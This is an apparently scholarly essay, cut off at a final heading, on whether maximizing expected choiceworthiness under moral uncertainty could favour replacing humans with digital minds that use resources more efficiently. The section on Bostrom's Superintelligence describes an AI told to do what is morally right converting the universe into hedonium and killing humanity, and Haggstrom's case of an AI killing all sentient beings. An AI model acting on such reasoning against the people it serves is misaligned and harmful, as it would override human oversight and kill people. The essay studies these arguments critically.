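# Whether expected choiceworthiness favours replacing humans with minds that use resources better

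## Choosing when unsure which moral theory is true

Expected choiceworthiness is a measure for ranking options when the chooser does not know which moral theory is true. It averages the strength of the moral reasons for an option according to each theory, giving more weight to theories the chooser finds more likely. Philosophers developed it with fairly ordinary dilemmas in mind, such as whether someone with £20 should eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. In *Moral Uncertainty*, a book-length defence of the approach, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) point out that this person may know every relevant fact about the nets and still not know whether she has to give, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. This is moral uncertainty, as opposed to empirical uncertainty about what will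 happen.

The same measure applies to much larger choices. Suppose an agent (a person, a government, a machine) has the power to decide what becomes of humanity. It can leave humans alive with the resources they need, or it can kill or displace them and give those resources to other minds, perhaps digital ones, that get far more well-being out of each unit. Assume for simplicity that the agent knows exactly how both futures would go, but not whether morality requires as much well-being as possible or forbids killing people whatever the gain. The worry is that a sensible-looking policy for handling moral uncertainty might lead the agent to replace humanity even though it thinks the theories in favour of doing so are probably false.

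A *moral theory* here is anything that ranks the options by the strength of the moral reasons for them. It can be a complete system or a view on one disputed point, such as whether killing is worse than letting die. The agent's *credence* in a theory is the degree to which the agent believes it, from 0 to 1. An option's *choiceworthiness* according to a theory is the strength of the moral reasons for it, and those reasons need not concern good outcomes. The *stakes* on a theory are the difference in choiceworthiness between the options.

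### What the agent is unsure about

Some of the agent's doubt is about how to compare outcomes that contain different people. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) sets out the main positions. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone in it, past, present and future. It makes no difference whose well-being it is, so a world of other minds is better than a human world if its sum is larger. The total view is only a theory of value, to which total utilitarianism adds that one ought to maximize that value.

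On the average view, an outcome is better when the average lifetime well-being of everyone who ever lives is higher, so doubling the population at the same level of well-being improves nothing. The view could still favour replacing humans, since replacements who were much happier than humans would raise the average.

Person-affecting theories start from the idea that it is good to make people happier but neutral to create happy people. One version, presentism, counts only people who exist now or existed in the past. Another, necessitarianism, counts only people who will exist whichever option the agent chooses. Under both versions, the happiness of minds that exist only because the agent created them cannot make up for what the humans lose.

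Deontological constraints prohibit certain acts, however much good those acts would do. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill, 2024), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the principle that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, even to save more innocent people. An agent certain of that principle would not kill humans to make room for anyone. It is harder to say what an agent should do if it only suspects that the principle is true.

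### The rule and a worked case

Write *c*ᵢ for the agent's credence in theory *i* and CWᵢ(A) for the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory. The expected choiceworthiness of A is then

EC(A) = *c*₁ × CW₁(A) + *c*₂ × CW₂(A) + … = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ × CWᵢ(A)

and the rule is to choose an option for which this sum is highest. The usual name is maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, a paper critical of the rule, gives a small case that shows how it works. An agent can get out of some trivial social awkwardness by lying. She has one third of her credence in Kantian ethics, on which lying breaks a fundamental moral law, and two thirds in classical utilitarianism, on which the lie is slightly better because it leaves people slightly happier. Baker's numbers are only for illustration:

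| | Kantian ethics (credence 1/3) | Utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

The expected choiceworthiness of telling the truth is (1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 1) = 4, and that of lying is (1/3 × −100) + (2/3 × 2) = −32. So she ought to tell the truth, even though she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that she ought to lie.

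Only the differences in value between the options affect the ranking. The difference between telling the truth and lying, which is what is at stake, is 110 on Kantian ethics and 1 on utilitarianism. Weighted by her credences, that is 36.7 in favour of telling the truth and 0.7 in favour of lying. Lying would come out ahead only if her credence in Kantian ethics fell below 1 in 111, or about 0.9%. The theory with the largest stakes gets this advantage, whether or not it has strict prohibitions. When the choice is about how to use everything within reach, that theory may well be the total view.

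### Why treat moral doubt like any other doubt

People insure their houses even though they do not expect a fire, because losing the house would be much worse than losing the premium. Greaves and Ord make the same point about locking a bicycle. The chance of theft on any given day is probably below 5%, but locking the bike is much less trouble than losing it. Under MEC, the same reasoning applies to a moral theory that one probably rejects. One refrains from an act that would be gravely wrong if the theory were true, provided that refraining would be only a small loss if it were false.

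The comparison with insurance is imperfect. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, so a policy makes sense only for someone who gives a ruinous loss more weight than its size in money. Standard MEC is risk-neutral, so it doesn't include this extra caution. In Baker's example, a risk-neutral gambler turns down a sure $49 for a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. MacAskill and colleagues are open to a more cautious version of MEC, and they claim that whatever attitude to risk is right for ordinary uncertainty is also right for moral uncertainty.

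The argument for treating moral uncertainty like other uncertainty is that we are uncertain about propositions of all sorts (biological or not, necessary or contingent) and don't switch to a new decision rule for each sort. It would be odd if moral propositions were the only exception. We can assign probabilities even to propositions whose truth could not have been otherwise. For example, someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7. In the same way, it makes sense to talk of the chance that utilitarianism is true, even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise.

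I find no better case in this literature than the one about chicken.

Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is empirical, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which attributes make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she would have reason to put a good deal of effort into finding out which kind she has before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre. The case supports treating both kinds alike, but it does not show that averaging is the right treatment for either, least of all when a credence is tiny and the stakes are vast.

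### Following one's favourite theory

The simplest rival, called My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory one has most credence in. People who call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and act accordingly do roughly this. The rule is attractive because it can protect humans from the powerful agent. If the agent's highest credence is in a theory that forbids killing humans, it spares them, no matter how much value another theory assigns to replacing them. But the protection lasts only while such a theory ranks highest. An agent with 51% of its credence in total utilitarianism would act on total utilitarianism alone, however terrible the result according to every other theory it finds plausible.

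Greaves and Ord have three objections to the rule of following the theory one finds most likely. First, an agent considering many theories might have only 10% credence in its favourite, and the rule could then lead it to choose an option that it is 90% sure is much worse than another. Second, the agent would have no reason to find out what the other theories imply, even those it finds nearly as likely. Third, the rule's verdict depends on how one divides moral views into separate theories.

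MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, illustrate the counting problem with a choice about killing one person to save ten. The agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so she kills. She then learns that her utilitarianism was really two slightly different theories, with 30% credence in each. The theory that forbids killing is now her favourite, so she must not kill, even though both versions of utilitarianism permit it and her confidence that it is permissible has not changed. Defenders of the rule have proposed counting two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. But then a theory with 2% credence can override 98 close variants of a rival that have 1% each and all agree about the choice at hand.

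Gustafsson (2022) had defended My Favourite Theory, but gave it up in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* for a reason other than these problems, which did not much trouble him. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise its credence in one of them to 0.6, but not which one. It will then choose between an option that scores 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a compromise that scores 4 on both. My Favourite Theory requires the first option. If the first theory is true, the new argument has a probability of 0.6 of favouring it, so the expected score of following the rule is (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4 on that theory and, by symmetry, 3.4 on the second. The agent can therefore see in advance that following the rule has a lower expected score on both theories than choosing the compromise. This seems a stronger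 objection than the counting problem, because it doesn't require comparing units of value between theories.

### Comparing stakes across theories

MEC needs such comparisons, and they are its most vulnerable part. Greaves and Ord show why with two possible populations. One has 4 people at an average well-being of 50, for a total of 200. The other has 16 people at an average of 25, for a total of 400. An agent who splits their credence equally between the total and average views might reason that the larger population is better by 200 on the first and worse by 25 on the second, so its expected value is 87.5 higher. But suppose the average view uses 50 million and 25 million instead of 50 and 25. That view still ranks the populations the same way and keeps the same ratio between any two differences in value, yet the smaller population now has the higher expected value, by about 12.5 million.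 If a theory consists only of rankings and these ratios, its unit is arbitrary, and so is any sum that combines its values with another theory's.

Some philosophers conclude that no comparisons between theories, or *intertheoretic comparisons*, are possible. The others have three main ways of making them.

The **shared content** approach sets the exchange rate between two theories using something whose value they agree about. The total view and presentism both count the well-being of people alive now, so it is natural to give a unit of it the same value on both. They then differ only about everyone else. This works well when two theories are alike except on one point, but it can fail even between closely related theories. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, on which benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. A prioritarian might value a life at the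 square root of its length in years. Extending a life from 16 years to 25 is then worth 9 units to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian. Extending it from 64 to 73 is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only about half a unit to the prioritarian. The exchange rate set by one case is therefore nearly double the rate set by the other.

A structural approach matches some mathematical feature of the theories' scores, regardless of what the theories are about. For instance, it might give each theory the same distance between its best and worst option, which is a form of normalization. This approach can be applied even to theories with nothing in common. However, an agent who uses it can no longer believe that one theory has more at stake overall than another, as people seem to when they come to think that animals matter, or that nothing does.

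**A universal scale.** On this approach, theories already measure choiceworthiness on one common scale, so two theories can agree on all rankings and ratios and still differ in how much everything matters. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who has always given extra weight to her family and comes to believe that everyone's welfare counts equally. She may now think that her family matters only as much as she thought strangers did, or that strangers matter as much as she thought her family did. The verdicts are the same in both cases, but the stakes are higher in the second.

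A common scale makes comparisons between moral theories meaningful, but it doesn't supply the numbers. Gustafsson compares the problem to converting between two currencies, which requires a non-arbitrary exchange rate that an overarching currency doesn't provide. MacAskill and colleagues propose that the agent spread its credence across many versions of each theory, with little on absurd ones, such as a prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life for someone in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism. The agent can then calculate expected choiceworthiness, but a powerful agent doing so needs a view on how many happy lives would weigh as much as the wrong of killing one person, and neither the total view nor a ban on killing contains that figure.

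## How a small credence in the total view can settle a choice, 2003 to 2017

There could be very many of those happy lives. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support if a later civilization settled them. He put the number of stars at roughly ten trillion (10¹³).

If about ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them at once. Bostrom cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and he estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. On those figures, one star could run 10²⁵ simulated human minds, and the supercluster could run 10³⁸. The same stars would therefore support 10¹⁵ times as many simulated minds as biological humans.

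Bostrom uses these numbers to measure the loss from delay. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ lives that could have been run on computers, or about 10²⁹ a second. Counting only biological humans, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second. He meant both figures to be cautious. A speculative paper had put the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives a century or more, but only by assuming that a civilization could make productive use of everything now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing.

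Bostrom thinks a utilitarian should care more about making sure that galaxies are settled at all than about speeding up technology to settle them sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything we do now could change the date of settlement by years or decades at most, so never settling would be much worse than settling late. Reducing the probability of failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years (1% of a billion years is ten million). He concludes that, for a utilitarian, maximizing expected utility comes down to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" He defines an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. According to *Astronomical waste*, a topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, later writers often use "astronomical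 waste" for the loss from never settling, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

The argument works on any view, utilitarian or not, where one person's welfare counts no less because many others are also well off, and where it makes no difference when a life takes place. Welfare could include noble character or the appreciation of art. Even someone who values diversity, and so sees less value in each additional life, reaches a similar conclusion if a significant part of what she values still adds up across lives.

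A person-affecting utilitarian gets a different result, since she does not count lives that would never begin. In 2003 extinction would have cut perhaps 40 years from each of some six billion lives, a disaster that Bostrom puts in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. She should care a great deal about preventing it, but not to the exclusion of everything else. However, Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to give less than about a 1% chance that some people now alive will share in the settlement of space. If extra resources would keep improving their lives without sharply diminishing returns, her stakes could be astronomical too, and she would want technology to arrive quickly as well as safely.

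So the total utilitarian should put safety first, while the person-affecting utilitarian faces a harder trade-off. Bostrom does not say what to do if one is unsure which of them is right.

### Theories on which nothing is at stake

Jacob Ross gave part of an answer in his 2006 paper *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism*, which considers theories on which it never matters what anyone does. On a *uniform* theory, every option is equally good. Such a theory adds the same amount to the expected choiceworthiness of each option, so it cannot change their order. Greaves and Ord give the example of an agent with credence 0.999 in a uniform theory and the remaining 0.001 split equally between two ordinary ones. She ranks her options as she would with credence one half in each ordinary theory and none in the uniform one, so her near-certainty that her choice makes no difference does not affect what she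 should choose.

Ross wanted to set nihilism aside in the same way. Tarsney (2018), in *Rejecting Supererogationism*, quotes his example of someone who must send a runaway trolley left or right. She has credence 0.99 in nihilism and 0.01 in a theory on which sending it left is better. Her small credence in that theory gives her some reason to send it left, and nihilism gives her no reason to send it right, so she should send it left.

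This is harder to defend than the claim about uniform theories, because a nihilist thinks that nothing is better than, worse than or equal to anything else, so she doesn't regard the options as equally good. MacAskill, in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013), objects that the principle behind Ross's argument can make an agent's preferences circular. Suppose there are three options, O, P and Q. On one theory O is better than P, on another P is better than Q, and on a third Q is better than O. On each theory, the remaining option cannot be compared with the other two. If the agent ignores any theory that doesn't rank the pair she is considering, she should prefer O to P, P to Q, and Q to O.

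Tarsney's repair is to count two things as equally good if neither is better than the other, anything better than one is better than the other, and both are better than the same things. If nothing is better than anything, every pair passes this test trivially, so nihilism counts as a uniform theory after all. Under the theories in the circle, some pairs fail. On the first of them, for instance, O is better than P but Q isn't, so O and Q are not equal. The repair deals with the circle, but a stranger problem remains, because a convinced nihilist should also disbelieve the rule that tells her to ignore nihilism. Tarsney answers that at least one rule of rational choice must bind people whether or not they believe it. Otherwise, someone unsure of a rule would need a further rule for handling that doubt, and so on forever.

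Greaves and Ord call a theory overpowering when it determines the choice despite having low credence, because much less is at stake on its rivals. In the extreme case the rival is a uniform theory, on which nothing is at stake. An easy way to make any theory overpowering is to declare everything in it a million times more important. An agent can resist that by having very low credence in the inflated version, as Ross suggested. Greaves and Ord wanted a case in which the total view's stakes grow only because there are more people, without anyone inflating the unit of value.

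### How the rival views value a population

They compare theories by each theory's formula for the value of a population. Let *n* be the number of past, present and future people in the population, and *m* their average well-being.

| Theory | Value of the population |
|---|---|
| Total view | *n* × *m* |
| Average view | *m* |
| Variable value I | *m* × g(*n*) |
| Variable value II | f(*m*) × g(*n*) |
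| Presentism | *n* × *m*, counting only people who exist now or existed in the past |
| Necessitarianism | *n* × *m*, counting only people who will exist whichever option the agent chooses |

The philosopher Thomas Hurka's variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views. The function g rises with the number of people, but by less and less, and never passes a ceiling. For example, if g(*n*) were *n* ÷ (*n* + 10 billion), it would be 0.5 for ten billion people and 0.9 for ninety billion, and it would never reach 1. The function f also rises by less and less as average well-being goes up. Each theory on the list can give extra weight to the worse off by using a different kind of average for *m*, and Greaves and Ord's results still hold.

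Their simplest scenario adds one person whose life is good but below average. Suppose everyone else has a well-being of 50 and the newcomer has 20. On the total view, this is an improvement of 20, whether there were nine people before or ten billion. On the average view, it makes things worse, by an amount that shrinks as the existing population grows. With nine people, the average drops from 50 to 47. With 999 it drops to 49.97, and with ten billion it drops by three billionths of a unit. The loss on the variable-value views also shrinks towards zero, and on presentism and necessitarianism the newcomer doesn't count.

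An agent with any credence in the total view will therefore approve of the addition if the existing population is large enough. The exchange rate between the theories only affects how large it must be. If the agent multiplies every difference on the average view by a million, the population needs to be about a million times larger. Hurka designed the variable-value views to agree with the total view about small populations and with the average view about large ones, which matches a common intuition. Greaves and Ord point out that an agent who splits her credence between the total and average views does the reverse. She is more likely to side with the average view when there are few people, and she sides with the total view when there are many.

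### Extinction and settlement

In the extinction scenario, the agent can give everyone alive a slight benefit, but doing so slightly raises the risk of extinction. Greaves and Ord use "extinction" to mean only that no generation follows the present one. Nobody alive dies early, and the present generation enjoys the benefit whether or not extinction follows.

Say that the benefit comes to *b* units of well-being over the whole present generation, and that it raises the probability of extinction by *r*. If humanity survives, there will be *N* future people with average well-being *w*. On the total view, the safe option is better by

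*rNw* − *b*

and this grows without limit as *N* grows. On presentism the risky option is better by *b*, however large *N* is. Necessitarianism gives the same answer if the future people's existence depends on the choice.

The average view may even favour safety, because Greaves and Ord assume that future people will be better off than present ones, so losing them would lower the average. But the stake on this view can never exceed the difference in average well-being between present and future people. The variable-value views limit how much value additional people can add. So on every theory in the table except the total view, the stakes stay below some finite limit, however many people the future might contain.

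The inequality behind the result is short. Let *p* be the agent's credence in the total view, and suppose that the rest of her credence is in presentism and that a unit of well-being for a living person has the same value on both. She should choose the safe option if *p*(*rNw* − *b*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*, which simplifies to

*prNw* > *b*

If her credence in the total view falls to a tenth of what it was, the inequality still holds as long as the future population, *N*, is ten times larger. Likewise, *r*, the action's effect on the probability of extinction, can be tiny if *N* is large enough. Because *N* appears only on the left, if the total view settles the choice at one population size, it also settles it at every larger size.

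The settlement scenario works the same way. People at some future date can give up a little well-being to send expensive missions that will found new populations on other planets. Earth's later inhabitants are no better or worse off for it. The settlers' lives might be mediocre, but they are worth living. On the total view, each additional settlement adds the same amount of value, so with enough settlements the gain exceeds any fixed sacrifice. On the person-affecting views, only the sacrifice counts. On the average view, settlement may be good or bad, depending on conditions on the other planets, but any loss is limited by how far the average can fall.

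### Two calculations

None of this shows that any real population is big enough. Greaves and Ord therefore work through both cases with numbers, for an agent who splits their credence between the total view and a person-affecting theory. They use the shared content approach and stress that every input is open to debate.

| | Extinction risk | Space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| People at stake | 7 billion new people per century | 100,000 planets, each with a tenth of Earth's population |
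| How long they last | 1 million years in expectation | 200,000 years per settlement on average |
| Their lives | 100 years each | Half as good as present lives |
| Cost to present people | 0.1% of each person's lifetime well-being | 10% of their quality of life for 100 years |
| What the cost buys | A cut of 1 in 100,000 in the probability of imminent extinction | Settlements that spread to all 100,000 planets |

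A million years is 10,000 centuries, so in the extinction case 70 trillion people could still be born. Cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 saves 700 million of those lives in expectation. The sacrifice is 0.1% of seven billion lifetimes, or seven million. If future lives are as good as present ones, the sacrifice yields a net gain of 693 million lifetimes on the total view and a loss of seven million on the person-affecting theory. The ratio is 99 to 1, so the total view decides the matter if the agent's credence in it is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting theory.

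That ratio depends heavily on the inputs. If the same sacrifice cut the risk by only 1 in ten million, it would save seven million lives in expectation, exactly equal to the loss, and even someone certain of the total view would be indifferent. The same would be true if humanity could expect to last only 10,000 more years. Greaves and Ord consider their figure of a million years very conservative. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, a typical mammal species lasts one or two million, and the Earth should stay habitable for something like a billion. Even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years would by itself bring the expected figure to ten million. Their other inputs have less support. Greaves and Ord give no evidence that sacrificing 0.1% of everyone's well-being would reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000, and the reduction presumably depends on how the money is spent.

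The settlement case is easier to work out in Earth-centuries, where one Earth-century is all the well-being on Earth over a hundred years. Each of the 100,000 planets, about one in a million of those in our galaxy, would support a tenth of Earth's population at half the quality of life for 2,000 centuries. That makes 100 Earth-centuries per planet and ten million altogether. The sacrifice is a tenth of one Earth-century. The gain is therefore about 100 million times the sacrifice, so a credence in the total view of just over 1 in 100 million is enough for the agent to favour settlement.

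Greaves and Ord add that the total view would still decide the choice at any remotely reasonable credences if there were only ten settlements and each lasted only a thousand years. This seems too strong, because those settlements would provide 5 Earth-centuries of well-being, or 50 times the sacrifice, so the agent would need more than 2% credence in the total view to choose them. Greaves and Ord suggest that an honest inquirer's credence in the total view and its close relatives should probably be at least 1%, so someone could meet that standard and still decide against the settlements. In the extinction case, an agent with exactly 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the person-affecting theory is indifferent. The large-population results hold at any credence above zero, but whether the total view decides a modest case depends on ordinary disagreements about how plausible it is.

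All of this assumes the shared content approach. Overpowering arises less easily under structural approaches, and Greaves and Ord say only that it can still occur under some of them.

### Critical levels

Critical-level views need separate treatment because their stakes also grow with the number of people. On these views, adding someone improves the world only if her well-being is above some level α. The value of a population is *n* × (*m* − α), where *n* is the number of people and *m* is their average well-being. The total view is the version with α equal to zero. Defenders of other versions usually set α higher, so that creating a person whose life is barely worth living makes the world worse.

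Suppose that an agent has 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level α. Together they contribute

0.4*nm* + 0.1*n*(*m* − α) = 0.5*n*(*m* − α/5)

to the expected value of a population. This is exactly what a credence of 50% in a single view with critical level α/5 would contribute. In general, an agent with credence in several critical-level views acts as though she had all of it in one, whose critical level is the average of theirs weighted by credence. So the theory that overpowers the others in large populations is usually this averaged one and not the total view itself.

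It makes little practical difference if future people will be very well off. But if α is 20, the averaged level is 4, and a future full of people at a well-being of 3 counts as bad. Each added person makes that future worse, without limit, so if the population is large enough, the badness outweighs any positive value the bounded theories can assign. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that their conclusions could reverse if additional lives were mediocre, or if the agent had a lot of credence in views with a very high critical level. They think it reasonable to expect that future people's well-being will be above the averaged level in the extinction and settlement cases.

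### The Effective Repugnant Conclusion

For many people, the main reason to reject the total view is that it implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons*. This is the claim that for any population, however large and well off, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. It follows because enough small amounts of well-being add up to more than any given sum.

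Under MEC, the total view can decide a choice even for someone who thinks it is almost certainly false. Suppose an agent with 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view is comparing ten billion people at a well-being of 100 with a larger population at a well-being of 1. On her exchange rate, raising the average by one point is worth as much on the average view as giving one point to each of ten billion people is on the total view. Someone certain of the total view would prefer the larger population once it had more than a trillion people. This agent's 99% credence in the average view only raises that threshold to about 99 trillion.

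Greaves and Ord call the general claim the Effective Repugnant Conclusion. It holds that for any population of very happy people, an agent guided by expected value will rank some population of barely worthwhile lives above it. Because of critical levels, they can prove only a weaker version, in which everyone's life is barely above the agent's averaged critical level. If that level is close to zero, the two versions differ little, and the weak one will hardly satisfy people who object to the strong one. If the level is high, the agent has other problems, since she must count many good lives as bad additions.

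The effective version is somewhat easier to accept than the original. An agent can believe that the smaller, happier population really is better and still rank the larger one above it, because the loss is modest on most of the theories that oppose the larger population. Changing the exchange rate doesn't avoid the result, because it only changes how many people are needed, and the conclusion sets no limit on the number. Greaves and Ord think one could reasonably take this as evidence against the rule, at least in extreme cases.

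### The limits of the result

The paper doesn't prove that the total view and related views overpower every possible theory. A "Reverse Total View", which assigns each population the negative of its value on the total view, would have equally large stakes on the other side. Nobody believes that theory, but any theory whose stakes grow without limit in these scenarios could avoid being overpowered. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious rival except the critical-level views has such stakes. They also leave out theories on which some populations cannot be compared, partly because of the trouble MacAskill found with incomparability. Averaging across theories requires a number from each one, and these theories provide none for comparing some pairs of options.

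A larger gap, for an agent with power over humanity, is that all the theories in the paper are theories of value, so they don't include a ban on killing. None of the scenarios involves killing anyone, and present people lose at most a little of their well-being. Greaves and Ord say that someone might use the resulting ranking of outcomes within moral limits on what she may do, and they set aside the harder problem of also being unsure about those limits.

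In both the extinction and the settlement case, the total view overpowers the other theories and favours human survival. Person-affecting theories, which focus on the people who already exist, recommend running the risk of extinction or staying on Earth. Someone who wants humanity to continue therefore has good reason to welcome the influence that the total view has even at a credence of a few per cent. But the formula *n* × *m* does not distinguish between species, and human descendants come out ahead in these cases because the only alternative is that nobody exists.

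## From preserving humanity to replacing it, since 2014

Suppose the agent can also fill the universe with minds that get more well-being than humans do from the same matter and energy. The total view ranks that future above a human one. Bostrom's 2003 figures imply that a supercluster could support about a quadrillion times as many simulated lives as biological ones. If all the lives are equally good, choosing biological humans over simulated minds therefore loses about a quadrillion times as much value as choosing an empty supercluster over biological humans. Bostrom was counting simulated *human* minds, which many people would accept as humanity's descendants, but the total view gives no reason to prefer minds that resemble ours.

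Robert Nozick imagined a similar problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His "utility monsters" gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose, so utilitarianism seems to require that we all be sacrificed to them. Nozick thought this plainly unacceptable. Parfit accepted that it is hard to picture a life millions of times more worth living than the best human life, but he pointed out that a population millions of times larger than ours could have as much well-being in total without any of its members being strange. The monster could therefore be a crowd of people with good lives, which is harder to dismiss as a fantasy or regard as monstrous.

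### An AI told to do what is right

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers what goal to give an AI far more intelligent than humans. One option, which he calls moral rightness, is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and leave it to work out what that is, because it might be able to settle ethical questions that humans have not.

In *Superintelligence 24*, a summary written for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2015) notes that this goal gives the AI something to do only if moral realism is true. Moral realism is roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The AI could check that first and do something else if realism is false. If realism is true, she writes, moral rightness is a better goal than the main alternative, doing what humans would want if they knew more and had reflected for longer. But she adds that the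 result of pursuing moral rightness "may be terrible for us".

It would be terrible if, for instance, the true theory were hedonistic utilitarianism, on which an act is right only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom 2014) quotes Bostrom's view that the AI might then convert the accessible universe into *hedonium*, matter organized to generate as much pleasure as possible. In *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, Bostrom explains that such an AI would run digital minds in euphoria and omit any mental faculty that isn't essential for pleasure. Existing human brains aren't the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die". The AI could kill us without any ill will, simply because our atoms would be more useful elsewhere.

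Haggstrom adds a case in which the AI doesn't create anyone. Suppose every sentient being experiences more suffering than pleasure. The best achievable balance of pleasure over suffering is then zero, and the AI reaches it by killing everything that can feel. Most people say they are happy, but Haggstrom thinks we could have evolved to be deluded about that.

Bostrom would rather keep one galaxy in a hundred billion for humans, and he admits that this means not always putting moral permissibility first. Haggstrom objects that if the theory is true, sparing the galaxy is still a monstrous act. The galaxy might then hold 10²⁴ happy beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, and the hedonium elsewhere would not excuse that loss. He shares Bostrom's preference but doubts that anyone can hold it while giving great weight to morality. Grace thought the chapter had too little on the underlying question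 of what to do if there is an objective morality and we don't care about it.

The AI in Bostrom's example kills humans because it has established that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness might kill them even if it thought the theory was probably false, provided the theory implied that enough was at stake. A theory that isn't hedonistic could also lead it to do this.

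### Nine routes to a super-beneficiary

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could far outdo humans on most popular accounts of what makes a life go well. They use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, because they find the term "utility monster" potentially offensive. A *super-patient* is a being with higher moral status than a human, so its interests count for more even when they are no stronger. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could have a higher status than ours. Shulman and Bostrom mostly rely on the less controversial assumption that digital minds could have at least equal status.

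They describe nine routes to super-beneficiaries. Four of these make sense on almost any account of well-being, and the simplest is reproduction. Anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does over centuries. An owner could also delete a mind and immediately replace it with the newest edition. There might then be huge numbers of mature minds with very short lives, and if dying young is a great loss, they would have a strong claim to the resources to live longer.

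Digital minds would probably also have a lower cost of living. Hardware should become much cheaper than supporting a human brain and body, and virtual goods tend to cost less than houses and cars. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life.

Another advantage of digital minds is speed. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Running faster takes more hardware, so a subjective year doesn't necessarily get cheaper. But a digital mind could keep turning wealth into more life beyond the limit of what a rich human can buy.

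The last general route is to change the size of the mind. If well-being rises more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds, and if it rises faster, a few giant ones. It would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. Even if they were, the human brain probably wouldn't be the best design, because much of the cortex processes detailed visual information and blind people are no less aware than anyone else.

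Two routes work only if pleasure matters. In one, which Shulman and Bostrom call *hedonic skew*, a mind could spend more of its time in the pleasant states that humans already know. Our pleasures evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and boredom and tolerance weaken them. Engineers could build a digital mind without those limits. Similar changes might eventually improve human lives, but drastically altering a human brain would be expensive, and the result might no longer be the same person.

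The other, *hedonic range*, is more speculative. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal or sexual encounter affects those chances nearly as much per second. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. If so, an engineered mind might feel pleasures as good as our worst pains are bad, or states outside human experience.

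If well-being consists in getting what one wants, designers could give minds preferences that are very easy to satisfy. A mind might want there to be at least fourteen stars, or want someone to press a certain red button at least once. On a functional account of preferences, it wouldn't have to be conscious. Some philosophers would exclude such preferences as unreasonable, as they exclude an obsessive wish to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. But designers could avoid this objection by giving digital minds ordinary desires for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfying them with few resources in virtual reality.

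Giving a mind superhumanly *strong* preferences is harder, because it isn't clear what that would mean. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a million changes none of its choices, so we can only infer from those choices how strong each preference is compared with its others. Comparing stakes across moral theories raises much the same problem. Scaling every agent's preferences to count equally would mostly rule out super-beneficiaries of this kind, but a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a person. Shulman and Bostrom consider weighting agents by their bargaining power instead, but object that this comes close to "might makes right".

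The ninth route applies if some things are good for us whatever we feel about them. Digital minds might know more than any human could, keep up more and deeper friendships, and pursue very elaborate projects without losing motivation. They could begin life with perfect moral motivation and never do anything wrong. Some philosophers think well-being is flourishing according to one's own nature. Digital minds could presumably do that too, although Shulman and Bostrom admit that it is less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be.

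They think having so many routes makes it more likely that at least one will work. That seems right, but the routes are not independent. All of them assume that digital minds can have interests that matter morally, and most are much weaker if a digital mind cannot feel anything. Still, this would make little difference to an agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness. With only 1% credence that digital minds can have well-being, its expected gain would be a hundred times smaller, but the possible advantage is a factor of 10¹⁵.

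### Whether to create them

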